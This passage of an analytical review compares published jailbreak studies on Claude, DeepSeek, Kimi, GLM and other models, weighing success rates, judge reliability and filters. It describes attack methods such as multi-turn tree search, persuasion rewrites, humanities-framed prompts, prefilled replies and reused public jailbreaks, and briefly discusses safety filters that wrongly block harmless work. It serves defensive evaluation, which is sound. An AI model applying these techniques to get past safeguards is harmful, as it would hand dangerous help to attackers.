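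Franco's claim that adaptive attacks dominate is a little too broad. Adaptive attacks and persuasion together produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 97% of those on Fable 5, but Franco's version of persuasion isn't adaptive. Without persuasion, the shares are 76% and 92%. On Fable 5.1, persuasion produced 47% of the confirmed jailbreaks.

The last row of the table is the only fair total, because persuasion and tree search are the only families Franco ran in full on all three models. That row covers 15,652 attempts per model, so chance accounts for less than half a percentage point either way. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 comes almost entirely from persuasion, which produced 362 of the 380 additional successful attacks on Fable 5.1. Tree search produced the other 18, too few to show that the two models differ in resisting it.

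The study reports no success rates for the plain requests, either sent once or repeated 24 times. About a fifth of the requests fall in a category that includes medical, legal and financial advice, and a model might reasonably answer some of these without any attack. The results therefore show how often each model gave help that the judges considered harmful, but not how much of that help the attacks caused.

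### Different weaknesses in each model

With tree search and persuasion combined, Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate in nine of the ten categories. The exception was child safety, where 75 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 77 against Fable 5.

Opus 4.8 was weakest on child safety (10.8%) and cybersecurity (9.2%). Attacks succeeded on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing or ransomware and 21.9% of those involving exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw). The two Fable models gave no confirmed help with exploit development and almost none with phishing or ransomware.

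Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable to requests that can pass for professional or creative work. Attackers succeeded on 45.6% of attempts in the psychological manipulation subcategory, 31.7% in white-collar crime and 27.6% in violence or gore. Persuasion worked on 15.7% of criminal and economic requests to Fable 5.1, compared with 0.5% for Fable 5.

Fable 5's main weak point was misinformation. At 21.7%, it was the worst of the three models there, despite having the best overall result.

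An operator choosing a model for a particular job would learn more from these rates than from the totals. However, some subcategories contain only a few dozen requests, and Franco picked out the highest of 55 rates for each model, so the most extreme rates would probably be somewhat lower if the test were repeated.

Cybersecurity requests also explain the apparent gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on PAIR. Without them, the success rates calculated from the published counts are about 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.7% against Fable 5. The comparison is rough because the two runs covered different subcategories, but it doesn't suggest that Fable 5 was generally better at resisting PAIR.

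### Most successes came early

Just over half of the successful tree searches on each Fable model succeeded in the first round. Franco's text gives 247 of 477 for Fable 5 and 364 of 670 for Fable 5.1. These totals don't match the tables, which give 393 and 685, and 477 is the number the June panel confirmed. The shares are probably still about right.

Successes per prompt fall even more steeply in later rounds, because the first round sends at most three prompts per request, while the second can send nine and the third twelve. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 were more spread out but still came mostly in the first two rounds.

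One explanation is that the easy requests break at once, leaving the search to work on those that the model refuses under almost any framing. If so, an attacker would gain little by continuing. But the tree search stopped after three rounds, so we can't tell from it what would happen after a hundred, and in Feng and colleagues' experiments on smaller models, success rates continued to climb over a thousand attempts.

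### Attempts that got no answer

Across tree search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 on 76.4% and Fable 5 on 56.1%. Franco recalculated the success rates using only the answered attempts:

rate among answered attempts = successes / answered attempts = overall rate / share answered

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tree search:** successes in 7,826 attempts | 667 | 393 | 685 |
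| Overall rate | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Share answered (implied) | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Rate among answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| **Persuasion:** successes in 7,826 attempts | 235 | 33 | 597 |
| Overall rate | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share answered (implied) | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Rate among answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Franco publishes the share of attempts that got an answer only for the two attacks combined, but dividing each attack's overall success rate by its success rate among answered attempts gives the share for that attack. For tree search on Fable 5, this is 5.02 / 9.74, or about 52%. Roughly 4,030 searches got an answer, and 393 of those succeeded.

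Under tree search, the difference between the rates for Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%) is now well within chance, although Fable 5.1 remains slightly worse at 12.1%. Under persuasion, the models stay far apart. The correction raises Fable 5's rate there by more than half, so Franco isn't quite right that it "changes nothing", but Fable 5.1's rate is still almost 14 times as high.

Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came largely from refusing more often, whereas the persuasion results show a real difference in robustness.

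The division assumes that the unanswered attempts would have succeeded as often as the answered ones. The model is weaker than 9.7% suggests if a filter stopped mainly the most effective prompts, and stronger if the filter stopped mainly prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Each model also answered a different set of prompts, so it would be fairer to compare the models only on requests that all three answered. Franco presumably has the data to do this.

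Franco defines "answered" as getting a non-empty response. This is unclear for a tree search, which sends many prompts, because some could get text while others get nothing. For persuasion the definition is clear, which is another reason to put more weight on those results.

### Where the empty replies came from

Franco describes the empty replies as the model declining to engage, and lists output filters among the protections that the tests left out. Anthropic's documentation suggests that the tests of Fable 5 did include filters. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that automated safety checks run on every request to the model. Blocked requests come back as refusals unless the developer has arranged for Opus 4.8 to answer them.

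According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the content field is empty if a classifier blocks the request before the model has written anything. A model that declines a request itself usually writes at least a sentence of explanation, so an empty reply is more likely to come from a classifier.

The cybersecurity results fit this explanation. Anthropic built Fable 5's classifiers to block offensive hacking, and Fable 5 gave no confirmed help with exploit development. These results also suggest that Opus 4.8 wasn't answering Fable 5's blocked requests during the tests. If it had been, some of Opus 4.8's frequent failures on those requests would have appeared in Fable 5's results.

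However, cybersecurity makes up only about 9% of Franco's requests, so it can't account for most of the empty replies. At launch, Bricken and colleagues listed two other blocked areas, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but neither is a category on Franco's list. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers also detect jailbreak attempts, which could cover many more of the prompts. The current documentation has a "general harms" label for policy areas outside the named categories, but that label wasn't in the launch guide, and the study was published on 15 June, six days after Fable 5 came out, according to AI4I's *Jailbreaks and Frontier Models* (2026).

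Opus 4.8's empty replies may have a similar cause. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, starting with the Claude 4 models, classifiers can end a reply with a refusal. A technical fault could also be the cause, since a routing bug stopped Franco's PAIR run on Fable 5 partway through.

A log of the reasons given for each refusal might show whether a classifier or the model itself refused. Bricken and colleagues warn that both return the same "refusal" code, but the details attached to a classifier block usually name the classifier responsible. *RefusalBench* used such codes to trace Anthropic's refusals of biology prompts. Franco sent requests through a third-party gateway, which translates between companies' interfaces and may not have passed this information on.

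### Refusing more and being harder to break

An empty reply is a failure for someone trying to misuse Fable 5, whether a filter or the model produced it. The 5.02% figure is therefore the better estimate of what Franco's attacker could achieve against the system as it stood in June. The 9.7% figure is closer to a measure of the model's own resistance, which matters if an attacker gets around the filter or Anthropic loosens it.

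Franco's list has no harmless requests, so we can't use it to distinguish a careful filter from one that blocks half of all requests at random. The random filter would also halve the success rate of any one-shot attack.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the Fable models themselves rarely refuse harmless requests, while their filters block them more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports tests in which the production filters were off and the models received requests on sensitive subjects that they should answer. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of these requests and Fable 5.1 refused none. General overcaution in the model therefore seems unlikely to have caused so many empty replies, although none of the test requests was written as a jailbreak.

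The filters did stop harmless work. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned them conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Artificial Analysis's finding that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, a collection of capability tests. These tasks aren't attempts at misuse, so most of the handovers were probably false alarms.

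Anthropic has since loosened the filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on 7 August that reduced biology-related handovers by about 85%. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should also see around 60% fewer false alarms about cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. Looser filters may be one reason Fable 5.1 answered more of Franco's prompts than Fable 5 had. Franco's June results also predate the August update, so they describe a stricter version of Fable 5 than the one customers have used since.

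A model can block more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, 5.3% of plain harmful requests got a reply that facilitated the harm. With the system prompt from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, that share fell to 0.5%, while refusals of acceptable requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The reduction in harmful replies seems worth the extra refusals, at least for requests with no jailbreak attached.

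### How well the ranking holds up

Franco kept every judge's verdict, which makes it possible to see how the combined rates change with the number of votes required.

| Model | 1 vote or more | 2 or more | 3 or more | 4 or more | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

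Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate when the threshold is one or two votes, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when it is three or more.

In the table, going from four votes to five reduces the rate by a factor of 4.2 for Opus 4.8 but only 2.0 for Fable 5.1, although Franco writes that the factor is similar for every model. Franco sees the widening gap between the two Fable models as a sign that Fable 5.1's replies really were harmful. That is plausible, but the last vote needed was often Gemini's, so the gap may partly reflect one unusually strict judge's threshold for harm.

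#### A different attacker for Fable 5.1

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together, using a modified Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters as the attacker. Some months later, Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker, a modified Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters, because the first was no longer the strongest available. Fable 5.1 may therefore have faced a better attacker.

Franco gives three reasons to think this explains only part of the gap between the Fable models. A stronger attacker should help about equally with every attack, but persuasion improved much more than tree search. Attacks on child safety requests became less successful under tree search, which a better attacker shouldn't cause. The two attackers are also similar in size and come from the same series.

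The first reason is weaker than it looks. A clumsy attacker has up to 24 tries in a tree search but only one in the persuasion attack, so better writing could easily matter more for persuasion. Franco also writes that the gap in answered tree searches is exactly zero, but the table gives 9.7% and 12.1%. The second reason also has a problem, because that tree-search run changed the quick scoring model as well as the attacker. The panel confirmed 93.8% of the replies that the new scorer flagged, a far higher share than in any other run. The new scorer may have flagged only obvious cases, which would make Fable 5.1 look safer under tree search than it was.

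Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would help, as Franco acknowledges, but Fable 5's filters have changed since June. A rerun on Opus 4.8 would also be useful. For now, the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the most reliable of the three because both faced the same attacker and scorer. It supports Franco's main argument. Among answered attempts, the two models resisted tree search about equally well, but persuasion worked more than four times as often on Opus 4.8 as on Fable 5.

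#### Partial coverage and little human checking

PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5. If the Fable 5 run had continued, its 4.70% success rate could have gone up or down. Franco calls that rate a lower bound, but only the number of successes is one. Franco abandoned PAIR on Fable 5.1 because of its cost and never tried the static transformations on that model.

Nobody has checked a large sample of the tree-search or persuasion verdicts by hand, but Franco read some of the persuasion replies from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark but then supplied the requested material, sometimes as a list of things to watch out for. Franco counts these as jailbreaks and notes that anyone who read only the opening would misclassify them.

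That is reasonable if the rest of the reply gives an attacker something useful. This is harder to judge for psychological manipulation, Fable 5.1's worst subcategory, because books for victims of manipulation describe the same tactics. Anthropic similarly argues that some of Fable 5.1's replies on grooming are no more detailed than the literature on protecting children. Subject experts would have to read the full replies to decide how many of the 1,282 confirmed jailbreaks matter.

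Franco's laboratory also develops HackAgent, the open-source tool that ran the attacks. The study is independent of Anthropic, but a laboratory that makes an attack tool has some interest in showing that the tool works. That interest doesn't cast doubt on the counts, and Franco is open about most of the study's weaknesses. But it is a reason to be careful with the conclusion that these models are "reliably breakable", given that more than 91% of the tree searches on each model failed. An attacker could rely on getting a harmful answer to some question, but usually not to a particular one.

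### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Anthropic's tests support the view that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Fable 5 in some respects. With the production filters off and no system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmful replies to 3.1% of plain harmful requests, and Fable 5.1 did so for 5.3%. The test used no attacker model, so a stronger attacker can't explain the difference. The increase is much smaller than the one Franco found for persuasion, and Anthropic deliberately graded the replies strictly.

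Anthropic's reviewers also noticed the weakness that Franco's persuasion attack would exploit. They judged the new model somewhat more susceptible to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate, such as presenting an extremist persona as an academic exercise, but they didn't find the pattern widespread.

On Claude.ai, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 respond harmlessly to plain harmful requests at nearly the same rate (99.54% and 99.53%). The regression therefore matters most to developers who use the model through Anthropic's API and don't write their own safety instructions. Cybersecurity is another exception to the regression. Anthropic found the two systems about equally robust there with filters on, and Franco's rates for both were close to zero.

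The evidence on child safety is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 had already acknowledged room for improvement. Franco found that tree search's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1, and takes this as evidence that targeted fixes work. But persuasion's success rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, which cancels nearly all of the gain. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of child safety conversations and Fable 5 in 88%, a difference within the margin of error.

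Franco advises operators to repeat their safety tests on every new version instead of assuming that an update is at least as safe as the model it replaces.

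## The same attacks on models from different developers

Franco tested three Claude models, all from Anthropic, so that study can't show whether other companies' models would have resisted the same attacks better or worse. Other teams have tried one set of attacks on models from many developers and found much larger differences than Franco found among the Claude models.

Most of these comparisons include open-weight models. Testers can run these models on their own computers or access them through a hosting company or the developer's API. They can be sure that no filter affects the results only if they use their own computers.

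### Branching conversations with ten models

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) used TEMPEST, an automated multi-turn attack that Zhou and Arel had introduced earlier that year. It resembles TAP, the tree search described earlier, except that each branch is a conversation instead of a single prompt. An attacker model opens several conversations about the same harmful request. After each reply, it classifies how the target resisted and chooses one of seven strategies for its next message. A judge scores every reply from 1 to 10, and the search drops the lowest-scoring branches. The search stops when a reply scores 10 or the conversations reach five turns.

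Young tried the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench on ten models from eight developers. The "1,000 harmful behaviors" in the paper's abstract are these 100 requests counted once for each model. Of the 97,501 total queries, 31,208 went to the ten models being tested. The total also includes calls to the attacker model and the judge.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Requests broken | Queries to the target per request |
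|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 12 billion | 100% | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | 675 billion | 100% | 1 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu AI | 357 billion | 99% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 99% | 7 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 97% | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | Deep Cogito | 671 billion | 96% | 33 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 21 billion | 78% | 80 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 117 billion | 73% | 80 |
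| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 230 billion | 55% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 42% | 28 |

Six of the ten models gave harmful help with at least 96% of the requests. A request counts toward this rate if any reply in any branch gets the top score.

The conversation after the opening message hardly mattered for the weakest models. Mistral Large 3 complied with every request at the opening message, and Gemma 3 nearly always did. Young found that academic framings were the most effective openings, so these two results mostly measure susceptibility to one well-framed prompt.

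Young also reports the average number of turns before a jailbreak, which is 22.7 for MiniMax M2. No conversation could last longer than five turns, so this can't be the average length of a successful attack. It matches the number of stored attacker messages divided by the 100 requests, including those on which the attack failed.

#### Unequal effort against the strongest models

The search sent GPT-OSS 20B an average of 80 queries per request, almost three times as many as it sent Kimi K2 Thinking. Even if all 2,804 queries to Kimi K2 Thinking had gone to the 58 requests on which the attack failed, each would have received only about 48. The search probably ended early on those requests because it drops branches with low scores, and flat refusals score low. A more persistent attacker might have succeeded on more than 42% of the requests to Kimi K2 Thinking.

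With 100 requests per model, the 13-point gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2 is also just small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap between these two models and the six weakest is far too large to be explained by chance.

#### One model as attacker, judge and target

DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attack prompts and judged the replies, and it was also one of the ten targets. Young compared its verdicts on 500 conversations with those of Llama Guard 3, which agreed 78.8% of the time. DeepSeek labelled 74 conversations harmful that Llama Guard considered safe, and Llama Guard did the reverse on 32, so DeepSeek judged about 8 percentage points more of the sample harmful. A slight overestimate would weaken the main finding that the attacks usually work, although Young argues that it strengthens the findings.

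Without human labels, it is unclear which judge was right. The search also gave the judge up to 80 chances per request to mistake a harmless reply for a success. But even if the true rates were 20 points lower, six models would still have failed on more than three-quarters of the requests.

It is less clear how much harm these failures would do. One successful attack that Young describes produced a scandal story about a president, which the model had marked as entirely fictional. The story counts as much toward the success rate as instructions for a crime would. Young also didn't test the requests without an attack, so the results don't show how many the models would have answered anyway.

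#### Size and reasoning

Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often the attack succeeded against it (a rank correlation of −0.12, with *p* = 0.74). As in Niloy and Rahaman's test, there were too few models to rule out a fairly strong relationship. The two GPT-OSS models give a cleaner comparison because they come from the same developer. The larger has more than five times as many parameters, but the attack succeeded on only five fewer requests against it, a difference that could be due to chance.

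Young draws a stronger conclusion about reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests to Kimi K2 and 42% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking. Young treats these as the same model with reasoning off and on, and recommends reasoning as a safety measure that operators can simply turn on.

However, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model on 6 November 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot presumably trained it further, and that training could have made it safer whether or not it reasons before answering. A better test would switch reasoning on and off in a single model. Young also classifies Cogito 2.1 as a reasoning model, and it failed on 96% of requests. Reasoning can create weaknesses too. Young cites an attack on models' visible reasoning that cut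 refusal rates from 98% to below 2%.

#### Closed models in long conversations

All ten targets are open-weight, and two are small enough to run on a good desktop computer, although Young calls them all frontier models. The results therefore don't show how well the closed models that most people use, such as ChatGPT and Claude, resist the attacks. Young reached the targets through Ollama, a service that hosts open models, and couldn't tell whether Ollama or any other company had added filters.

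Some evidence suggests that those models are also vulnerable to long conversations. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The highest success rate was 88%. This isn't comparable with Young's rates because the requests and the attack were different, but it suggests that filters on commercial chatbots don't reliably stop multi-turn attacks.

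### Harmful requests rewritten as humanities exercises

Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, tested a much larger group of 31 models with single prompts. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, and had DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite them in five styles, including theological debate, bureaucratic prose and stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each rewritten prompt sets an exercise in interpretation or analysis, and a full answer would include the harmful material.

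The models gave unsafe replies to 3.84% of the original requests and 55.75% of the rewritten ones (55.14% in the results section). The rate for rewritten requests ranged from 36.8% for the least effective style to about 65% for the most effective.

These are one-shot rates, so repetition can't explain them. The attack is also static, because the rewriting doesn't depend on the target's replies.

The rates for individual models varied widely:

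| Model | Unsafe replies to rewritten prompts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% |

Galisai and colleagues used ordinary API access, so the rates for commercial models include the effects of any filters their developers run.

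The models differed even more on the most dangerous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe replies to rewritten requests about weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe replies to 90.7% of them. The published percentages imply about 45 such prompts per model, so a model with no unsafe replies could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

Other category results need more careful interpretation. The benchmark's "cyber offence" group contains privacy and intellectual property violations, so its 56.5% rate does not measure help with hacking. The highest rate for any single hazard, 69.0%, was for advice about elections. Four of the 15 hazards are kinds of specialised advice, and it is often hard to say what makes such advice harmful.

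#### A judge that errs toward "unsafe"

Three language models judged each reply by majority vote. The researchers instructed them to choose "unsafe" whenever they were uncertain. The published template included the reply but not the request, so the judges couldn't check whether an alarming passage had anything to do with what the attacker wanted. All three judges were also among the 31 targets, and one of them had written the attack prompts. The researchers sent uncertain cases to human reviewers, but they don't report how often the judges agreed with people.

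This lenient standard can't have added much to the 3.84%, since that figure includes any false positives on the original requests, but it could have added more to the 55.75%. Most replies to plain requests are short refusals, which are easy to judge. Interpretation exercises produce long, abstract discussions of dark texts, and a judge that must label doubtful cases "unsafe" would probably flag some that give an attacker nothing useful. The true gap may therefore be smaller than 52 points, but there is no human audit to show by how much.

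### Why rewriting worked where encodings failed

Encodings and other fixed transformations worked less than 0.2% of the time in Franco's tests of Claude models. The humanities rewriting, also a fixed transformation, worked on more than half of all attempts. Both results can be right because the tests differ in at least four ways.

The most obvious difference is in the transformations. Decoding a cipher gives a capable model the same harmful request it would have refused in plain text. A humanities rewrite changes the apparent task, so the model has to recognise the harmful purpose behind an unfamiliar one. The closest match in Franco's study is probably persuasion, in which a language model also rewrote each request once. It succeeded 3.0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8.

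The choice of models also matters. Claude models were among the most resistant to rewriting, and encodings might also have succeeded more often on Gemini or Grok. Nobody has run both sets of attacks on the same models, so we can't tell how much of the difference the choice of models explains.

The judging standards also differed. Galisai and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if two of three judges did, and their judges leaned toward "unsafe". Franco required four votes out of five. Requiring just one would nearly double Franco's combined rate on Opus 4.8.

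Finally, the teams started from different lists of requests, but this is probably not the main reason their results differ. MLCommons built a jailbreak benchmark from its own safety prompts, and the attacks in it raised the unsafe rate by 7.57 points, compared with about 52 for the humanities rewrites. Differences in the attacks, models and judges must account for most of that gap.

Whether an attack is labeled "static" is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work. The low success rates for ciphers show that models now resist one kind of disguise, but they give little reason to expect the same for others.

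### The US government's tests of Chinese models

Comparisons between Chinese and American models have attracted more political attention than the other tests. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and that all 50 worked. The attack success rate for OpenAI's o1-preview was 26%.

A larger CAISI evaluation, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic). When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models answered 8%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives response rates of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the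 American models on requests about phishing, malware and other restricted uses.

A gap this large is hard to explain by chance or judging errors, but training may not be the only cause. According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, which bypassed any filters on the company's own service. If the American models ran behind their developers' filters, the 8% figure partly reflects those filters. The result still describes what an attacker would face, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and run them unfiltered.

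The evaluation's four reference models came from only two companies, so it also shows less about American models in general than its title suggests. Galisai and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model, R1-0528, with a different attack. The model again did much worse than Anthropic's models and GPT-5.4, but it did about as badly as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly better than xAI's Grok 4.20. Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight Chinese model, did about as well as GPT-5.4. The developer seems to matter more to a model's resistance than the country or whether the weights are public.

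CAISI also has a stake in the comparison. It carried out the evaluation under a presidential plan that calls for assessing Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results as evidence of American dominance. This is a reason to look at the method closely, but not to dismiss the numbers. CAISI later reported considerably better results for another Chinese company.

#### A more resistant open-weight model

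For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested the American models through cloud APIs with their public safeguards on, including any specialised classifiers. It ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers from downloaded weights, and warns that the developers' own APIs might give different results.

The cyber part of the test used 30 questions, each with a clearly malicious purpose. CAISI first sent them without a jailbreak, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the one that worked best on each model. Choosing the best of 30 makes the test demanding, although the attacker has to use the same jailbreak for every question.

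GLM-5.2 still refused most of the questions. The best jailbreak tended to make the model's replies less detailed, so some of the apparent successes would have been of little use. The model had no filter around it, so these results suggest that safety training alone can provide reasonable protection against known jailbreaks. On biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models.

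These results don't show how well GLM-5.2 would resist a new or adaptive attack. The earlier GLM-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 72.3% of the humanities rewrites, and GLM-4.6 failed on 99% of requests in Young's test. Z.ai may have greatly improved the newer model, or CAISI's public jailbreaks may have been weaker. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so tests with prompts alone give a lower bound on misuse.

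### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests developers' safeguards, reports the sharpest contrasts between plain and attacked requests. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but each of three jailbreak techniques succeeded on 98% to 100% of the same requests in every domain.

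| Technique | Success rate | What the attacker has to control | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak | 100% | The user's prompt | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of authority | 99.6% | The user's prompt and the system message | 45 minutes |
| A prefilled reply | 99.6% | The user's prompt, the system message and the start of the reply | 150 minutes |

The team ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official API. If DeepSeek had any filters there, they didn't stop the attacks. An attacker with a downloaded copy of the model could presumably do at least as well.

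The public jailbreak is the most worrying of the three because it requires no special access. Someone wrote it for an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek evidently hadn't trained the new model to resist an attack that was already public. Developers can block a prompt like this on their own services once they know about it, but they can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

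Struppek and colleagues also checked whether the jailbreaks made the model less capable. A loss of capability would suggest that the model was complying but giving less useful answers, a problem StrongREJECT's developers found in 2024. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its normal ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks.

The post doesn't give the number of requests or explain how the team judged the replies, so the exact percentages are hard to assess. The conclusion that "low-skill attackers" could do this is only partly supported. It seems fair for the public jailbreak, which a person only has to copy, but the other two took professional testers 45 and 150 minutes.

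#### Writing the start of the model's reply

The same organisation tested Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI in November 2026. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model gave harmful help with 0.3% of plain requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When the attackers started the model's reply with the same short text each time, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%.

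This technique, called prefilling, is a stronger version of the attack in which Wei and colleagues told GPT-4 how to begin its reply. GPT-4 could ignore that instruction, but a model can't remove an opening the attacker has already written, and continuing it is usually more natural than stopping to refuse.

Users of an ordinary chat window can't prefill a reply, because they can't write the model's half of the conversation. Some developer APIs allow prefilling because it helps with harmless tasks, such as keeping replies in a fixed format. Anthropic removed the feature from its API starting with its 4.6 models. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can prefill a reply, since they control all the text the model reads.

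The 99.4% rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore applies to attackers with a downloaded copy or a hosted service that accepts prefilled replies. It doesn't measure what someone could achieve with prompts alone, and it shouldn't be ranked against the rates for Claude or GPT models. A comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is fairer if it uses only each model's prefilling result, and on that measure the two are about equally weak.

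Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Prefill-level Jailbreak*, give a more general reason for concern about open-weight models. These models have to rely mainly on their own refusals, while closed models typically have external defences. An output filter can catch a harmful answer however it began, but someone running the model privately has no reason to install one.

Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it announced the model on 24 October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). If that worked, a jailbroken copy would be less useful for hacking. An attack success rate doesn't measure this, because it counts how often a model agrees to help, not how useful that help is to a skilled attacker.

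Closed models also vary widely in how well they resist attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold across four leading closed models.

### What refusing plain requests predicts

Developers often publish how rarely their models comply with plain harmful requests. Several of these studies allow a comparison between that rate and the rate under attack. For the humanities benchmark, the plain-request rates in the table below are each developer's rate on rewritten prompts minus its published gap.

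| Models | Attack | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three models | Humanities rewriting | about 2.7% | 16.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Humanities rewriting | about 0.3% | 29.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Humanities rewriting | about 1.6% | 74.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Prefilled reply | 0.3% | up to 99.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Three techniques | 0% | 98–100% |

In the first three rows, Anthropic's models rank last by their plain-request rates, though they resisted the rewriting best. Those rates differ by only one or two percentage points, which the judges' errors could easily produce. Most leading models now refuse nearly all plain requests, so testing with such requests can't separate a robust model from a fragile one.

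A high rate on plain requests is much more informative than a low one. An attacker can always send the request unchanged, so a model that answers it is unsafe even if it resists other attacks. Mistral-7B, for example, had the highest rates both on direct requests and overall in Niloy and Rahaman's test. A test with plain requests can therefore rule a model out, but passing it is weak evidence of safety.

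Refusing plain requests also protects against people who ask once and give up. This protection matters less if more would-be attackers look for a jailbreak, and none of these tests measures how many do. When a working prompt for the model is already on social media, as it was for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an attacker only has to find it and copy it.

Even a model that refuses malicious questions with and without a jailbreak may help when the user doesn't state a malicious purpose. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI also gave the model ten tasks to develop working exploits for known software flaws, acting as an agent over as many as 300 turns. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found in a joint evaluation that Kimi K3's safeguards also allowed this kind of work. Refusing wouldn't always be right, since security researchers have legitimate reasons to develop exploits, but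 an attacker could ask for the same work without a jailbreak by leaving out its purpose.

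## Model size, capability and safety tuning

The three Claude models Franco tested withstood most attacks, while many small open-weight models complied with a single reworded prompt. But Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, complied with every request in Young's test, so size alone does not make a model safe. Models also differ in capability, refusal training, release date and whether filters protect them. These factors and size tend to change together, which makes it hard to tell what protects a frontier model.

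### More than 600 pairs of attacker and target

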